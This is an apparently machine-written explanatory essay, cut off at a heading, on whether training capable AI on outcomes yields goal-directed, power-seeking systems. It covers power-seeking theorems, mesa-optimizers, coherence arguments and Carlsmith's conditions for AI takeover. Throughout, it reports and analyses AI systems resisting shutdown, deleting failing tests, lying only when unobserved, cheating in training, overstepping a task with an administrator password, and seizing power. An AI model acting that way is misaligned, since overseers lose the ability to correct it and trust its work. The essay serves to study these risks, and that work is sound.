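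His reason is that long tasks in the real world keep going wrong in unforeseen ways. A system that changed targets after each setback would rarely reach its original one. So a system that succeeds must keep returning to its target and be good at getting around obstacles, which would include its operators if they tried to shut it down. *Learning to Want*, from the book's supplement, argues more generally that AIs able to do sufficiently impressive things will tend to want things in this sense, whether or not they feel anything.

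According to a later review of Soares's post, an investor may complain that language models don't work persistently toward distant goals, while a safety researcher takes comfort in the same fact. Engineers who fix this for the investor also remove the researcher's reason for comfort.

Soares calls the connection almost tautological, and much of it does follow directly from his definition. The main objection in the comments is that the definition leaves out where the target comes from. A system that is good at answering "Which action would maximise X?" may do equally well when asked about Y. In that case, its skill is working out which actions lead to which outcomes, and the user supplies the target. The commenter argued that the usual case for AI risk depends on people being unable to control what an AI wants, so it doesn't apply if a different prompt is enough to change the target.

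One defender of Soares replied by quoting his earlier explanation of why nobody can get a complete plan in advance. A plan for ten experiments with three possible results each would need $3^{10}$, or 59,049, final branches, and some results would call for concepts that nobody has yet. So either the plan must include a reasoner that works things out as results arrive, or people must keep coming back to ask what to do next.

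Another commenter saw no problem with coming back. In the commenter's example, an AI works on a six-month project, and a person reviews each hour of work and rates how promising it looks for the final goal. The project could succeed even if the AI only ever aims to produce an hour of work that the reviewer will like. The commenter accepted that this might reduce performance a lot, since a reviewer can't always tell which steps will help, but thought the size of the reduction was an open question.

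A third participant answered that the model, its prompt and the surrounding software together still want things in Soares's sense, and that whether people can see and change those wants is a separate question. This seems right, and it narrows the dispute. A critic can accept that systems which succeed at long tasks steer events, but has to deny that the model inside such a system keeps a target of its own that no prompt can change. Participants on both sides thought heavy reinforcement learning would make this harder to deny, because the system's persistence would then come less from instructions that people wrote and can read.

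### Why different goals favour the same means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of instrumental convergence in 2012. He argued that certain means raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

A robot stands at a junction. If it goes left, it reaches end state A and stays there forever. If it goes right, it enters a hall from which it can choose end state B, C or D. We give the robot a random goal by drawing a value for each end state, independently and from the same distribution, with no ties. Each of the four is equally likely to get the highest value, so going right is best with probability 3/4.

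If there are $n$ end states and only one is on the left, the probability is $(n-1)/n$, which is 0.9 for ten end states and 0.99 for a hundred. If A means the robot is switched off, avoiding shutdown is best under most random goals, even though none of them is about survival.

The effect depends on how far ahead the robot looks. Suppose the hall also has a value drawn from the same distribution, and the robot considers only the next state. It then compares A with the hall, and each is equally likely to have the higher value. The robot has no reason to keep its options open, because it doesn't plan far enough ahead to use them.

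Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved general results of this kind. They worked with Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, the probabilities of moving between them after each action, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. They defined the power of a state $s$ as

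$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

$R$ is a reward function, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward an agent can expect to collect from $s$ onward. The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how heavily later rewards count. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent cannot control where it already is, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over many reward functions. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, end state A has a power of 1/2 and the hall has a power of 3/4, which is the average of the largest of three draws.

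The theorems don't require random goals. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and reassign its values among the states in every possible way. In the robot's case, the values 4, 3, 2 and 1 can go to the four end states in 24 ways. A gets the 4 in six of them, and going right is best in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved that, given certain symmetries in the environment, if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, the first action is best under at least as many reassignments as the second.

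Exact symmetries are rare, so the researchers also proved a more widely applicable result for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. Such agents tend to end up in larger sets of final states, so they tend to avoid shutdown if they can't leave that state and could otherwise settle in several different ones. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favour staying alive over dying at once, although few resemble the game's real score.

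"Power-seeking" in this technical sense can be harmless. For example, a robot that avoids breaking a vase also keeps its options open. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and it says it has no formal account of when seeking power takes power away from someone else.

A larger difficulty is that designers don't choose goals at random. If they pick a goal for which A is best, the 18 other assignments make no difference. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers try to specify good rewards but suspected that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to find.

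Turner has since criticized how people use these theorems. Common reinforcement learning methods use the reward to decide how strongly to adjust the network after each action, but this does not mean that the finished network tries to get reward. The best possible policy for a reward function may therefore be a poor guide to the policy that training finds. He still thinks the theorems are relevant to systems that plan toward goals of their own.

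He also warns against predicting the outcome of training by counting possibilities. In one experiment, researchers trained networks on 992 of the 100 million addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. The networks generalised to new problems. Counting would have predicted the opposite, because the functions that get those 992 right and most of the rest wrong vastly outnumber the functions that can add. Training strongly favours some outcomes over others, so a claim that is true of most possible goals may not be true of most goals that training would produce.

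In a 2022 sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumptions that agents are optimal and can see their whole environment. They found that the result depends instead on whether changing a parameter, such as the agent's goal, can redirect its decision procedure toward other outcomes. This is possible even for an agent that samples a few plans at random and takes the best one. But the result is still about most settings of the parameter, and the one a developer chooses may be an exception.

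The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Some means would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue those means.
- They are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The robot example supports only the claim that some means help with many goals. Thorstad points out that agents usually have several goals. Money would help with many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. A critic can therefore accept that some means are widely useful and still deny that AI systems will pursue them with so little concern for everything else. Thorstad thinks the leading arguments for the catastrophic claim have not ruled this out.

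*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but may not tell us much about how future agents will behave. It finds the thesis more predictive if those agents can get absolute or nearly absolute power. This is plausible because whether a little extra power is worth the trouble of getting it depends on the goal, while nearly absolute power would help with almost any goal that concerns the state of the world. The thesis should therefore predict best in cases that nobody could safely set up as a test.

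### Whether training on results produces planners

Developers can turn intelligence into agency deliberately by building a planner. Training on outcomes might also produce a planner that nobody intended, which is more worrying.

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Most networks that classify images aren't optimizers either, because the training procedure did the searching. But training could also find a network that runs its own search, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is Greek for "below"), also called a learned optimizer.

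Natural selection has produced learned optimizers at least once. Plants follow fixed responses that worked in the past, while humans can plan, which lets them do things that are entirely new to evolution, such as building computers. Human aims can also differ from what evolution selected for, as birth control shows. Hubinger and colleagues use this analogy to show that learned optimizers can arise, and they don't expect it to survive close scrutiny. *The Road to Wanting* adds that planning must have become useful gradually. If it had been useless below the human level, mice would have kept brains the size of a spider's, which use less energy.

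Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of when a learned search would be worth having. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of policies that remain under consideration. Suppose training can supply $P$ bits in total and the system will face $N$ situations that each require completely different behaviour. Building a search that contributes $x$ bits in every situation costs $f(x)$ bits of training. The optimization available in each situation is then

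$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Training has to divide its effort among all the situations, while a learned search can put its full effort into whichever one comes up. Suppose that $P$ is 1,000 and that building a search worth 10 bits takes 500 of it.

| Different situations ($N$) | Bits per situation without a search | Bits per situation with a search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 60 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 |
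| 1,000 | 1 | 10.5 |

With these numbers, a search is worth building once there are more than 50 situations. The paper acknowledges that the model makes questionable assumptions. The most doubtful is that the situations have nothing in common. Where they overlap, rules of thumb can cover many of them, as with the 20 facts, and a search may become worthwhile only with many more situations than the table suggests.

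Their other argument resembles Yudkowsky's point to Ngo that a planner is more compact than a long list of rules. In their example, training that favours simple solutions might produce a general procedure for solving mazes even if it uses only one long maze, because the procedure is shorter than the list of turns.

They also list reasons why a search might not appear. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. A penalty on running time favours rules that training has worked out in advance. And gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may never produce a complete search if a partial one doesn't improve performance. But a system that can store intermediate results has more time to compute, which makes a search easier to run. Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer have this advantage.

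Someone who rejects this premise has to assume that those obstacles will hold. That assumption seems plausible for narrow tasks, but becomes less so as developers train systems on long, varied ones.

Some writers on simulators have proposed a more specific condition, the feedback gap, which is the delay, uncertainty or amount of inference that separates an action from its feedback. In their view, imitation and compression are enough when the gap is small, but a system facing a large gap needs intermediate aims to guide it until the result arrives. They point out that pretraining gives feedback almost immediately and yields mostly simulator-like behaviour, while AlphaZero is clearly an agent.

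The comparison fits the proposal but is weak evidence for it. AlphaZero's programmers wrote its search themselves, so delayed feedback can't explain why it searches. A better test would be to train identical systems on identical tasks and vary only the delay in feedback. If the proposal is right, training doesn't inevitably produce planners, because developers choose the tasks. Its proponents still worry that market competition may push companies toward long tasks with slow feedback.

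A learned optimizer might also pursue something other than what its developers rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to look for doors or for red things, since both earn the same reward in those mazes. If the doors are later blue and the mazes contain other red objects, an agent that looks for red things will navigate skilfully to those objects instead. Soares expects the same of systems that can handle long tasks. He argues that they must pursue some target, but that it will probably be a mix of things that correlated with success in training.

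So a harmless reward doesn't guarantee a harmless goal. Thorstad accepts that goals can go wrong this way, and mentions an agent that learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests. But he notes that many such examples involve very simple systems, and expects fewer errors from systems with broad knowledge and experience of many environments. Experiments on reward hacking in language models are beginning to test that expectation.

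### How a mild objective becomes ruthless

Byrnes makes the strongest claim about systems that search for results. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he calls reinforcement learning agents and planning algorithms "ruthless-ifiers". Given a harmless-sounding goal like "it's good if the human is happy", a search that scores only happiness will forcibly drug the person if that works more reliably than honest help, just as the search in the coding example deleted the test. Similarly, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", since overseers can only penalise the lies they detect.

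Byrnes says that this matches the experience of people who built such systems before language models became dominant. When their algorithms worked at all, they were ruthless unless someone took care to prevent it. One of Thorstad's examples fits this description. An agent scored on how few dry tomatoes it could see put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Byrnes doesn't object to ruthlessness in a program that plays chess or designs chips, but he thinks it becomes dangerous when the system can affect much more than its task.

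Thorstad doubts that capable systems would pursue their goals so literally. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. Thorstad told GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider giving people tumours to test cures. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

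That is decent evidence that the model understands what people mean by such a request, but weaker evidence against Byrnes, who regards today's language models as imitators and doesn't expect imitators of people to be ruthless by default. A model that describes what it would do also hasn't searched through plans and compared their results. So we can't infer from the good behaviour of a mostly imitative model how it would behave after training on results had replaced much of what it learned from people.

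Humans are the obvious counterexample, since they plan and most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes replies that evolution gave humans social instincts, and that nobody yet knows how to give an AI something equivalent. One reader suggested that a language model later trained on outcomes might keep human-like goals because it first learned by imitating humans. A critic of Byrnes needs something like this to stay true through as much outcome training as superintelligence requires.

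## The objection that capable systems need not pursue outcomes single-mindedly

The planner that Byrnes describes judges every option by how well it achieves one result. Dario Amodei, whose company trains the Claude language models, thinks that real AI models are different. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* first summarizes the pessimistic argument. In this argument, developers train a model to reach many different goals, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug. Gaining power helps with all of them, so the model learns to seek power in general and continues to do so in the real world, at people's expense.

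Amodei considers this a vague argument about incentives that people mistake for proof. He thinks one of its most important hidden assumptions is that a model necessarily pursues a single, narrow goal "in a clean, consequentialist manner".

### Many motives instead of one goal

Amodei's alternative begins with pretraining, when a model picks up a wide range of humanlike motivations, which he calls personas, from human writing. He thinks later training mostly selects among these personas rather than giving the model a new goal. Later training can also teach the model how to carry out a task, so it doesn't have to work out the method from the goal alone.

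His best evidence is an experiment at Anthropic that used real training environments. The researchers told Claude not to cheat in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated anyway, then began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. The destructive behavior stopped when the researchers instead invited Claude to cheat, explaining that this would help them understand the environments. If only incentives mattered, the new wording should have made little difference, because cheating still earned reward. What Claude learned seems to have depended on what the cheating implied about its character.

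Amodei still sees considerable risk. He denies that first principles make misalignment inevitable or even probable, but he expects models to keep developing strange behaviours, some of them destructive and some coherent and persistent, especially as models take on longer tasks. A model might imitate the rebellious AIs of science fiction, decide that humans deserve extermination because they eat animals, or seek power because it has a power-hungry personality, without calculating that power would be useful. He adds that the simple argument's other hidden assumptions should make us less worried about its specific scenario and more worried about behaviour nobody has anticipated.

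Yudkowsky has answered the complaint about single goals by arguing that an AI with a hundred goals would behave in much the same way as one that wants only paperclips. He says writers use the paperclip example because it makes the explanation easier. For example, an AI might value staples and the first million paperclips. After making those paperclips, it would put all remaining metal into staples, and it would have as much reason to acquire metal as an AI that only ever wanted staples.

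This answers the point about the number of goals well, but it assumes that the AI adds up the value of outcomes and maximises the total, which Amodei also doubts.

### Shaped cognition

In an online discussion of the essay, a commenter who defended Amodei's position proposed calling the alternative "shaped cognition". A consequentialist programming agent considers which actions would make a finished program most likely, and notices that taking over the world is one of them. An agent with shaped cognition has learned to do the kinds of things that produce good code. It might understand the argument for taking over the world and find no flaw in it, but it still wouldn't act on it, because training shaped it to write code, not to maximise the probability that the code exists. People do this too, agreeing that an argument is sound and then doing something else.

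The commenter's evidence came from research on human expertise. In most established fields, reasoning from consequences is error-prone and typical of novices, while experts see the right move at once. Most people also run their lives largely by doing what others do, which often works better than planning everything from first principles. But the commenter didn't think shaped cognition was enough for everything, since humans could not have reached the Moon without consequentialist reasoning. The two kinds of thinking also overlap, because experts do some local planning and planners rely on trained intuition to decide which strategies to consider.

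Experts acquire their intuitions through long practice in fields where similar situations recur, much as the Pong program acquired its moves, but nobody had that kind of practice at landing on the Moon. So the evidence suggests that an AI could do a lot of ordinary programming by shaped cognition, but it's less reassuring about doing new science or running a company, which developers also want AI to do. Shaped cognition also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since training can reward bad habits such as deleting failing tests.

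A critic in the same discussion replied that failures of human planning show very little, because people fail for many reasons. The critic suggested judging what consequentialism can do by looking at settings with fierce competition, the possibility of extreme success and no artificial limits on time or resources. The critic also argued that if one developer builds a powerful system that doesn't seek power, another can build a more powerful one that does, probably with less effort. The commenter agreed that such systems might be more powerful, but said the recklessness of other developers is a separate problem from the one Amodei was discussing.

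The argument from competition is strongest when AI systems compete directly for resources or control, and weaker when they compete for customers. A company that buys a coding tool wants working code, and would stop using a tool that diverted the company's servers to other purposes. Such customers reward planning that helps complete the task but have no obvious reason to reward planning beyond it.

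### The money pump and the coherence argument

The critic also claimed that we can know consequentialism is powerful without knowing anything about AI. Writers on alignment have often supported this claim with coherence arguments, which concern what happens to agents with inconsistent preferences.

Suppose an agent prefers laptop B to laptop C, A to B, and C to A, and will pay $10 for any swap it prefers. It starts with C. A trader swaps it B, then A, then C again, leaving the agent with its original laptop and $30 less. The trader can repeat this until the agent runs out of money, which is why philosophers call it a money pump. The agent could have kept C and its $30, so it has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would have been better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

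The coherence argument generalises from such cases. Its proponents say that any agent whose choices aren't consistent with maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. They argue that sufficiently advanced AI would avoid such strategies, so its choices would be consistent with maximising expected utility. Many then predict that such an AI would pursue goals, gather resources and resist shutdown.

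### Any behaviour fits some utility function

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to the last step in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. If utilities can depend on everything that happens, any behaviour maximises some utility function. We can give a utility of 1 to the exact history in which the agent pays $30 and ends up with laptop C, and 0 to every other history. The agent in the money pump then maximises its utility. So we can't infer whether an AI pursues goals in the ordinary sense from the fact that it maximises some utility function.

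Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, called this reasoning technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to restore the connection is to restrict what utilities can depend on. If they depend only on which laptop the agent has and how much money is left, no utility function fits the swaps, because each swap would have to raise utility even though the last one returns the agent to the same laptop with less money. The coherence argument then rules out this series of swaps. But the money pump doesn't give us a reason to expect an AI's preferences to concern such things.

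Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, gave the best-known reply to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She argued that even if coherence doesn't logically require an agent to pursue goals, the arguments describe a pressure in that direction. The laptop agent illustrates how this could work. It loses money every time round, so its owner has a reason to retrain it, and if the agent notices the losses, it has a reason to change its own preferences.

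This pressure is probably real, but it isn't obvious that it leads to dangerous goals. The agent could keep the trader from exploiting it by ranking the laptops consistently or by refusing all trades. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts Shah's logical point that any history of behaviour is compatible with coherence. A reader of Grace's essay added that a better argument for coherence wouldn't supply the main thing missing, which is an account of goal-directedness that distinguishes worrying agents from other agents.

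### What the theorems prove

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputed an earlier step in the argument. Writers on AI risk often cite theorems said to prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Thornley examined these theorems and found that none of them proves this.

The most famous is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent's preferences fit expected-utility maximisation if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

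- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X after we mix both with the same chance of Z.
- **Continuity:** no outcome is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.

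The theorem has nothing to do with dominated strategies. The complete class theorem, which is also usually cited, does concern them, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Dutch book arguments resemble money pumps, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences.

Thornley concentrates on completeness. An agent may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent between them, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. But it might still have no preference, which Thornley calls a preferential gap. Completeness rules out such gaps.

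A money pump could also exploit gaps in an agent's preferences, but the agent can guard against this. Suppose it has the egg and a dollar. It has no preference between this and the album, so it might swap. It also has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so it might swap again and end up a dollar poorer. But its preferences don't require either swap, so it can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg with the dollar, it would then keep the album. Thornley shows that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it knows which trades are coming and can reason backward from the last one, this policy protects it without ever requiring it to act against its preferences.

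The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has published money-pump arguments for all four axioms, but he assumes completeness in arguing for the other three. If the argument for completeness fails, the other arguments can't show that an agent with gaps in its preferences must satisfy those three axioms.

In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, one reader replied that Thornley needed a more convincing case against completeness and against other ways to build coherence arguments. Another thought his definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow. This reader would count any theorem proving that agents have some coherent property if they avoid some form of self-defeating behaviour, and said that such theorems exist. This is a fair complaint about the title, but those theorems may not show that the agents maximise expected utility.

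Thornley's result also doesn't show that an agent with gaps in its preferences is harmless. An agent that can't rank the egg against the album may still go to great lengths to get either one rather than nothing.

If there is only a pressure toward coherence, its strength matters. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who published the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* in 2025, thinks it may be weak. He notes that charisma and energy seem to contribute much more to people's success than immunity to money pumps. He also distinguishes between having inconsistent preferences at one moment and acting on different preferences at different times. An agent that refuses to lie today, even if this will lead it to tell five lies later, isn't minimising lies over its lifetime, but its preferences today can still be consistent. The theorems don't require them to stay the same tomorrow.

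### Goals can be small

Even a thoroughly consequentialist agent may have modest goals. Ngo argues that instrumental convergence leads to danger only if an agent's final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from a lot of power. For example, taking over a data centre wouldn't help an agent whose goal is to alphabetize a file within the next minute.

Scale is one of six traits Ngo uses to describe agency. The others are awareness of oneself as part of the world, planning, choosing by consequences, internal unity and flexibility. Each is a matter of degree, and an AI could have a lot of one and little of another. Ngo thinks agency consists of abilities that training has to develop, and doesn't emerge from intelligence alone. Training environments are small, so an AI would have to generalise well beyond them to acquire large-scale goals.

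Ngo also gives reasons to expect that AI systems might develop large-scale goals. Evolution never selected people for caring about events centuries away or on the other side of the world, but some people devote their lives to such things. Developers will also want AI to do work such as running a company, which requires considering worldwide effects over years. Many systems could still have small goals, but developers would have to give up some valuable uses to keep every system's goals small.

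### When seeking power is worth it

Thorstad's remark that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it raises the question of what else affects such a choice. In his series, Carlsmith separates three sets of conditions for an AI to seek power in the way that people fear:

- **Agency:** the AI makes plans, its plans drive its behaviour, it carries them out, and it considers plans that involve escaping human control.
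- **Motivation:** it cares about some outcome in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and use it.
- **Incentive:** all things considered, its best plan for seeking power looks better to it than its best alternative.

Writers who appeal to instrumental convergence often neglect the third condition, that the AI's reasons to seek power must outweigh its reasons not to. Carlsmith compares the AI to an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of success, but she may go to prison if she fails, and even if she succeeds, she'll have to lie, steal and live on the run. Her decision also depends on how much she likes her present life.

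As a rough inequality, she steals if

$$pA - (1-p)F - I > S$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $A$ is her ambition, or how much she values what she would gain, and $F$ is how much she wants to avoid failure. $I$ is her inhibition about what she would have to do, and $S$ is her satisfaction with the best honest alternative. Suppose $p = 0.5$, $A = 10$, $F = 12$, $I = 3$ and $S = 2$. The left side is then $5 - 6 - 3 = -4$, which is below 2, so she stays honest even though she wants the money very much.

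Now suppose that success is 99% certain and that she finds a way to get the money that doesn't trouble her conscience, so $I = 0$. The left side rises to about 9.8, and she steals, even though her ambition hasn't changed. As $p$ approaches 1 and $I$ approaches 0, the condition becomes $A > S$, so she needs to want the money only slightly more than her present life.

Carlsmith thinks this explains why the classic argument for AI takeover seemed so simple. Its proponents usually imagined a superintelligence that could take over easily and in many ways. Such a system would run little risk of failing, and could probably find a route that its inhibitions didn't rule out. For weaker systems, developers can change every term in the inequality. They can make a takeover less likely to succeed, make the honest alternative more attractive or train stronger inhibitions. Societies do much the same with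 crime, by making it difficult and teaching children that it is wrong.

He isn't especially optimistic about the other two conditions. Companies are already trying to build AI that plans and carries out long projects, so he expects systems to meet the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, by default. He finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence could take over easily if AI advances very fast. Even if it couldn't do so alone, he expects humanity to end up depending on both restricting what AIs can do and trusting them not to seize power.

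### How human-like safe motives must be

Inhibitions will help only if they hold in situations that training didn't cover. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that training will leave AI with a messy set of strange drives, and that a powerful AI with such drives will be catastrophic. In a later essay in the series, Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic but wrote only for himself, accepts that the drives may well be strange but doubts that this is enough to show that the AI will be catastrophic.

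He agrees that if an AI will reshape the whole future according to its values, small errors in those values could be disastrous. But he thinks developers should aim for an AI that follows instructions safely, and that the most important motives for this are about the AI's own actions. Before acting, such an AI would check whether the action follows its instructions, and refuse if it doesn't, even if refusing leads to a worse result later. It could still work for years toward a distant outcome because somebody told it to, without caring about that outcome for its own sake.

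Carlsmith compares rejecting bad options with recognising cats. A program can recognise cats reliably in new photographs even if its concept of a cat differs slightly from ours and a specially altered image can fool it. If we asked it to create the most cat-like image possible, those small differences might matter much more, because it would search for whatever scores highest on its own concept. Similarly, an AI might have a concept close to honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", and still refuse every dishonest plan it encounters, because rejecting bad options requires less precision than maximising a value.

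He admits that two difficulties remain. One is that an AI pursuing a distant goal may look for plans that its inhibitions don't quite forbid, as the search in the coding example did. The other is how strong to make the inhibitions, since a large enough gain will outweigh weak ones, but overly strong ones may make the AI so cautious about breaking rules that it becomes useless. Developers can't avoid this tension by giving every AI short-term goals, because some customers will want help with projects that last for years.

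The comparison with cats also leaves out the possibility that an AI with a strong goal might search for loopholes in its own rules, since ordinary photographs aren't designed to exploit weaknesses in the program. For this part of his argument, Carlsmith assumes that developers have already made the AI's rules good enough and ruled out an AI that fakes good behaviour during training. He thinks it is "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AI with strange drives to refuse power, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

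### Which premises the objections weaken

These objections do little to weaken the premise that a system can have knowledge without pursuing outcomes. Amodei's personas complicate it, since a model trained only to predict people may already contain motives that a later prompt or training can bring out. The objections barely weaken the premise that adding a preference and a search to a system makes it use its knowledge to steer events, because shaped cognition is a way to avoid adding them.

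The objection weakens the premise about common means more. Ngo's point limits the premise to goals of sufficient scale, and on Carlsmith's analysis, having a reason to seek power does not imply actually seeking it. This weakens the premise considerably for a system with limited options and strong inhibitions, but only slightly for one that could take over easily.

For familiar tasks, shaped cognition moderately weakens the premise that training on results produces a system that steers, but it weakens the premise less for long, unfamiliar tasks. Shah and Thornley rebut one argument for the premise, that any sufficiently advanced AI must maximise expected utility. But Soares's argument from long tasks and Hubinger and colleagues' argument from varied situations don't depend on that claim, so most of the support for the premise remains.

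## What evidence would separate the two views

Soares and Byrnes argue from what training on results ought to do to a system. Training runs can show what it actually does, but only if researchers ask questions on which the two views disagree. Three questions come close to that:

1. Does outcome training produce abilities that were absent before it, or does it make existing ones reliable?
2. Does agency learned on one kind of task spread to unrelated situations?
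3. Can developers remove the outcome search and keep the ability?

### How to answer them

Researchers usually look for new abilities with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100. If outcome training raises the success rate to 80%, it has made an existing ability reliable. If the base model fails in many thousands of attempts and the trained model succeeds regularly, it makes more sense to call the ability new. The line between these cases is blurry, because a model that succeeds once in a million attempts will almost always fail a thousand times in a row. Lucky guesses can also make a model look capable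 when it isn't. On a question with four options, random guessing finds the right answer within ten attempts about 94% of the time, so proofs and programs make better tests than multiple choice.

Another method keeps the base model's weights fixed and looks for an input that brings out the ability. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) uses soft prompts, which are sequences of learned vectors placed before the input. If 256 of these vectors recover most of what reinforcement learning added, the base model could already do most of it with the right input. But the soft prompt was trained on the answers of a model trained on outcomes, so its success wouldn't show that anyone could have found the ability without that training.

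The second question matters because agency can be confined to one domain, as it is in a chess program. A model trained to make software tests pass might learn to be persistent only when it works on code. If the same model worked around a missing calendar permission when asked to schedule a meeting, that would be evidence that its persistence had spread beyond code.

To answer the third question, a chess programmer can switch off the search and see how well the rest of the program plays. A language model has no such switch, but developers can train another copy without rewards, or show it finished answers with the planning cut out, and measure how much less skilled it is than the original.

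### What each view predicts

The combined view in this table accepts both of the others, as Byrnes does.

| Question | Source view | Conversion view | Combined view | Who predicts the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does outcome training add new abilities? | Yes, and more of them as training continues | Mostly no, it makes existing abilities reliable | Yes | Source and combined. Early in training, all three expect better reliability |
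| Does agency spread to unrelated situations? | No prediction | Yes, especially after long and varied tasks | Yes | Conversion and combined |
| Does the ability survive without the outcome search? | Yes, up to about the level of the best examples to imitate | Yes, for the most part | Yes, up to about the level of the best examples to imitate | Source and combined. For skills that good examples already cover, all three |

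The combined view requires a yes to both of the first two questions, so no single row can identify it. The last row separates the views only for skills that go beyond any example a model could copy. Byrnes regards current models as imitators, so he could accept a "no" to the first two questions for them without changing his mind about superintelligence.

### Two copies with the same skill

The cleanest experiment starts with two copies of one base model. Researchers train one, the outcome copy, by reinforcement learning on, say, programming problems with automatic tests, and save everything it writes. They train the other, the imitation copy, to reproduce the outcome copy's successful transcripts, without giving it any scores. They check that both copies solve the same share of new problems of the same kind when allowed $k$ attempts at each problem. They repeat this check for several values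 of $k$, because two models can solve the same share with one attempt and very different shares with a hundred. They also keep the original base model for comparison.

Both copies then face unfamiliar problems, such as logic puzzles if they trained only on programming. They also face situations where overstepping the task would make it easier to finish. For example, an agent told to update a web page might find an administrator's password that would let it skip a slow approval step.

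Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, give the mathematics of this kind of imitation. Training the imitation copy $q$ on all the responses of the outcome copy $\pi$ amounts to minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a training prompt, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero only if both copies give every response the same probability, so a perfect imitator would behave exactly like the outcome copy on the training prompts. The formula does not constrain behaviour on other prompts. If the copies behave differently there, the cause is how they learned, since they learned to do the same things on the training prompts.

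Using only successful transcripts complicates this, because someone must select them by their results. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) counts as reinforcement learning a method that samples a model's own answers and imitates the correct ones. In the matched experiment the answers come from another copy, so the overlap with reinforcement learning is smaller, but a careful version would add a third copy that imitates failures as well as successes.

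### What the four results would mean

If the copy trained on outcomes does better on unfamiliar problems and also goes beyond its task more often, that would favour the combined view, since the training would have added both capability and agency that the transcripts did not provide.

If the copy trained on outcomes does better on unfamiliar problems but is no more likely to overstep, that would support the view that consequentialist reasoning is a general source of capability. It would also be evidence against the premise that training hard on outcomes tends to produce a system that steers events, at least for tasks like those in the experiment.

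The conversion view predicts that the two copies will be equally good at unfamiliar problems and that the outcome copy will overstep more. This result might not rule out the source view, because the imitation copy got its abilities from a model trained on outcomes. To test the source view, researchers would also have to compare both copies with the base model. If both copies solve problems that the base model never solves, the ability may have come from outcome training and been passed to the imitation copy through imitation.

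If the copies perform alike on both tests, comparing them with the base model matters even more. If neither copy oversteps more than the base model does, training on these tasks produced no measurable agency. If both do, the transcripts probably passed on the agency. In that case, developers could not make a model safer just by training it on examples from a rewarded model instead of rewarding it directly.

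### Published studies that come close

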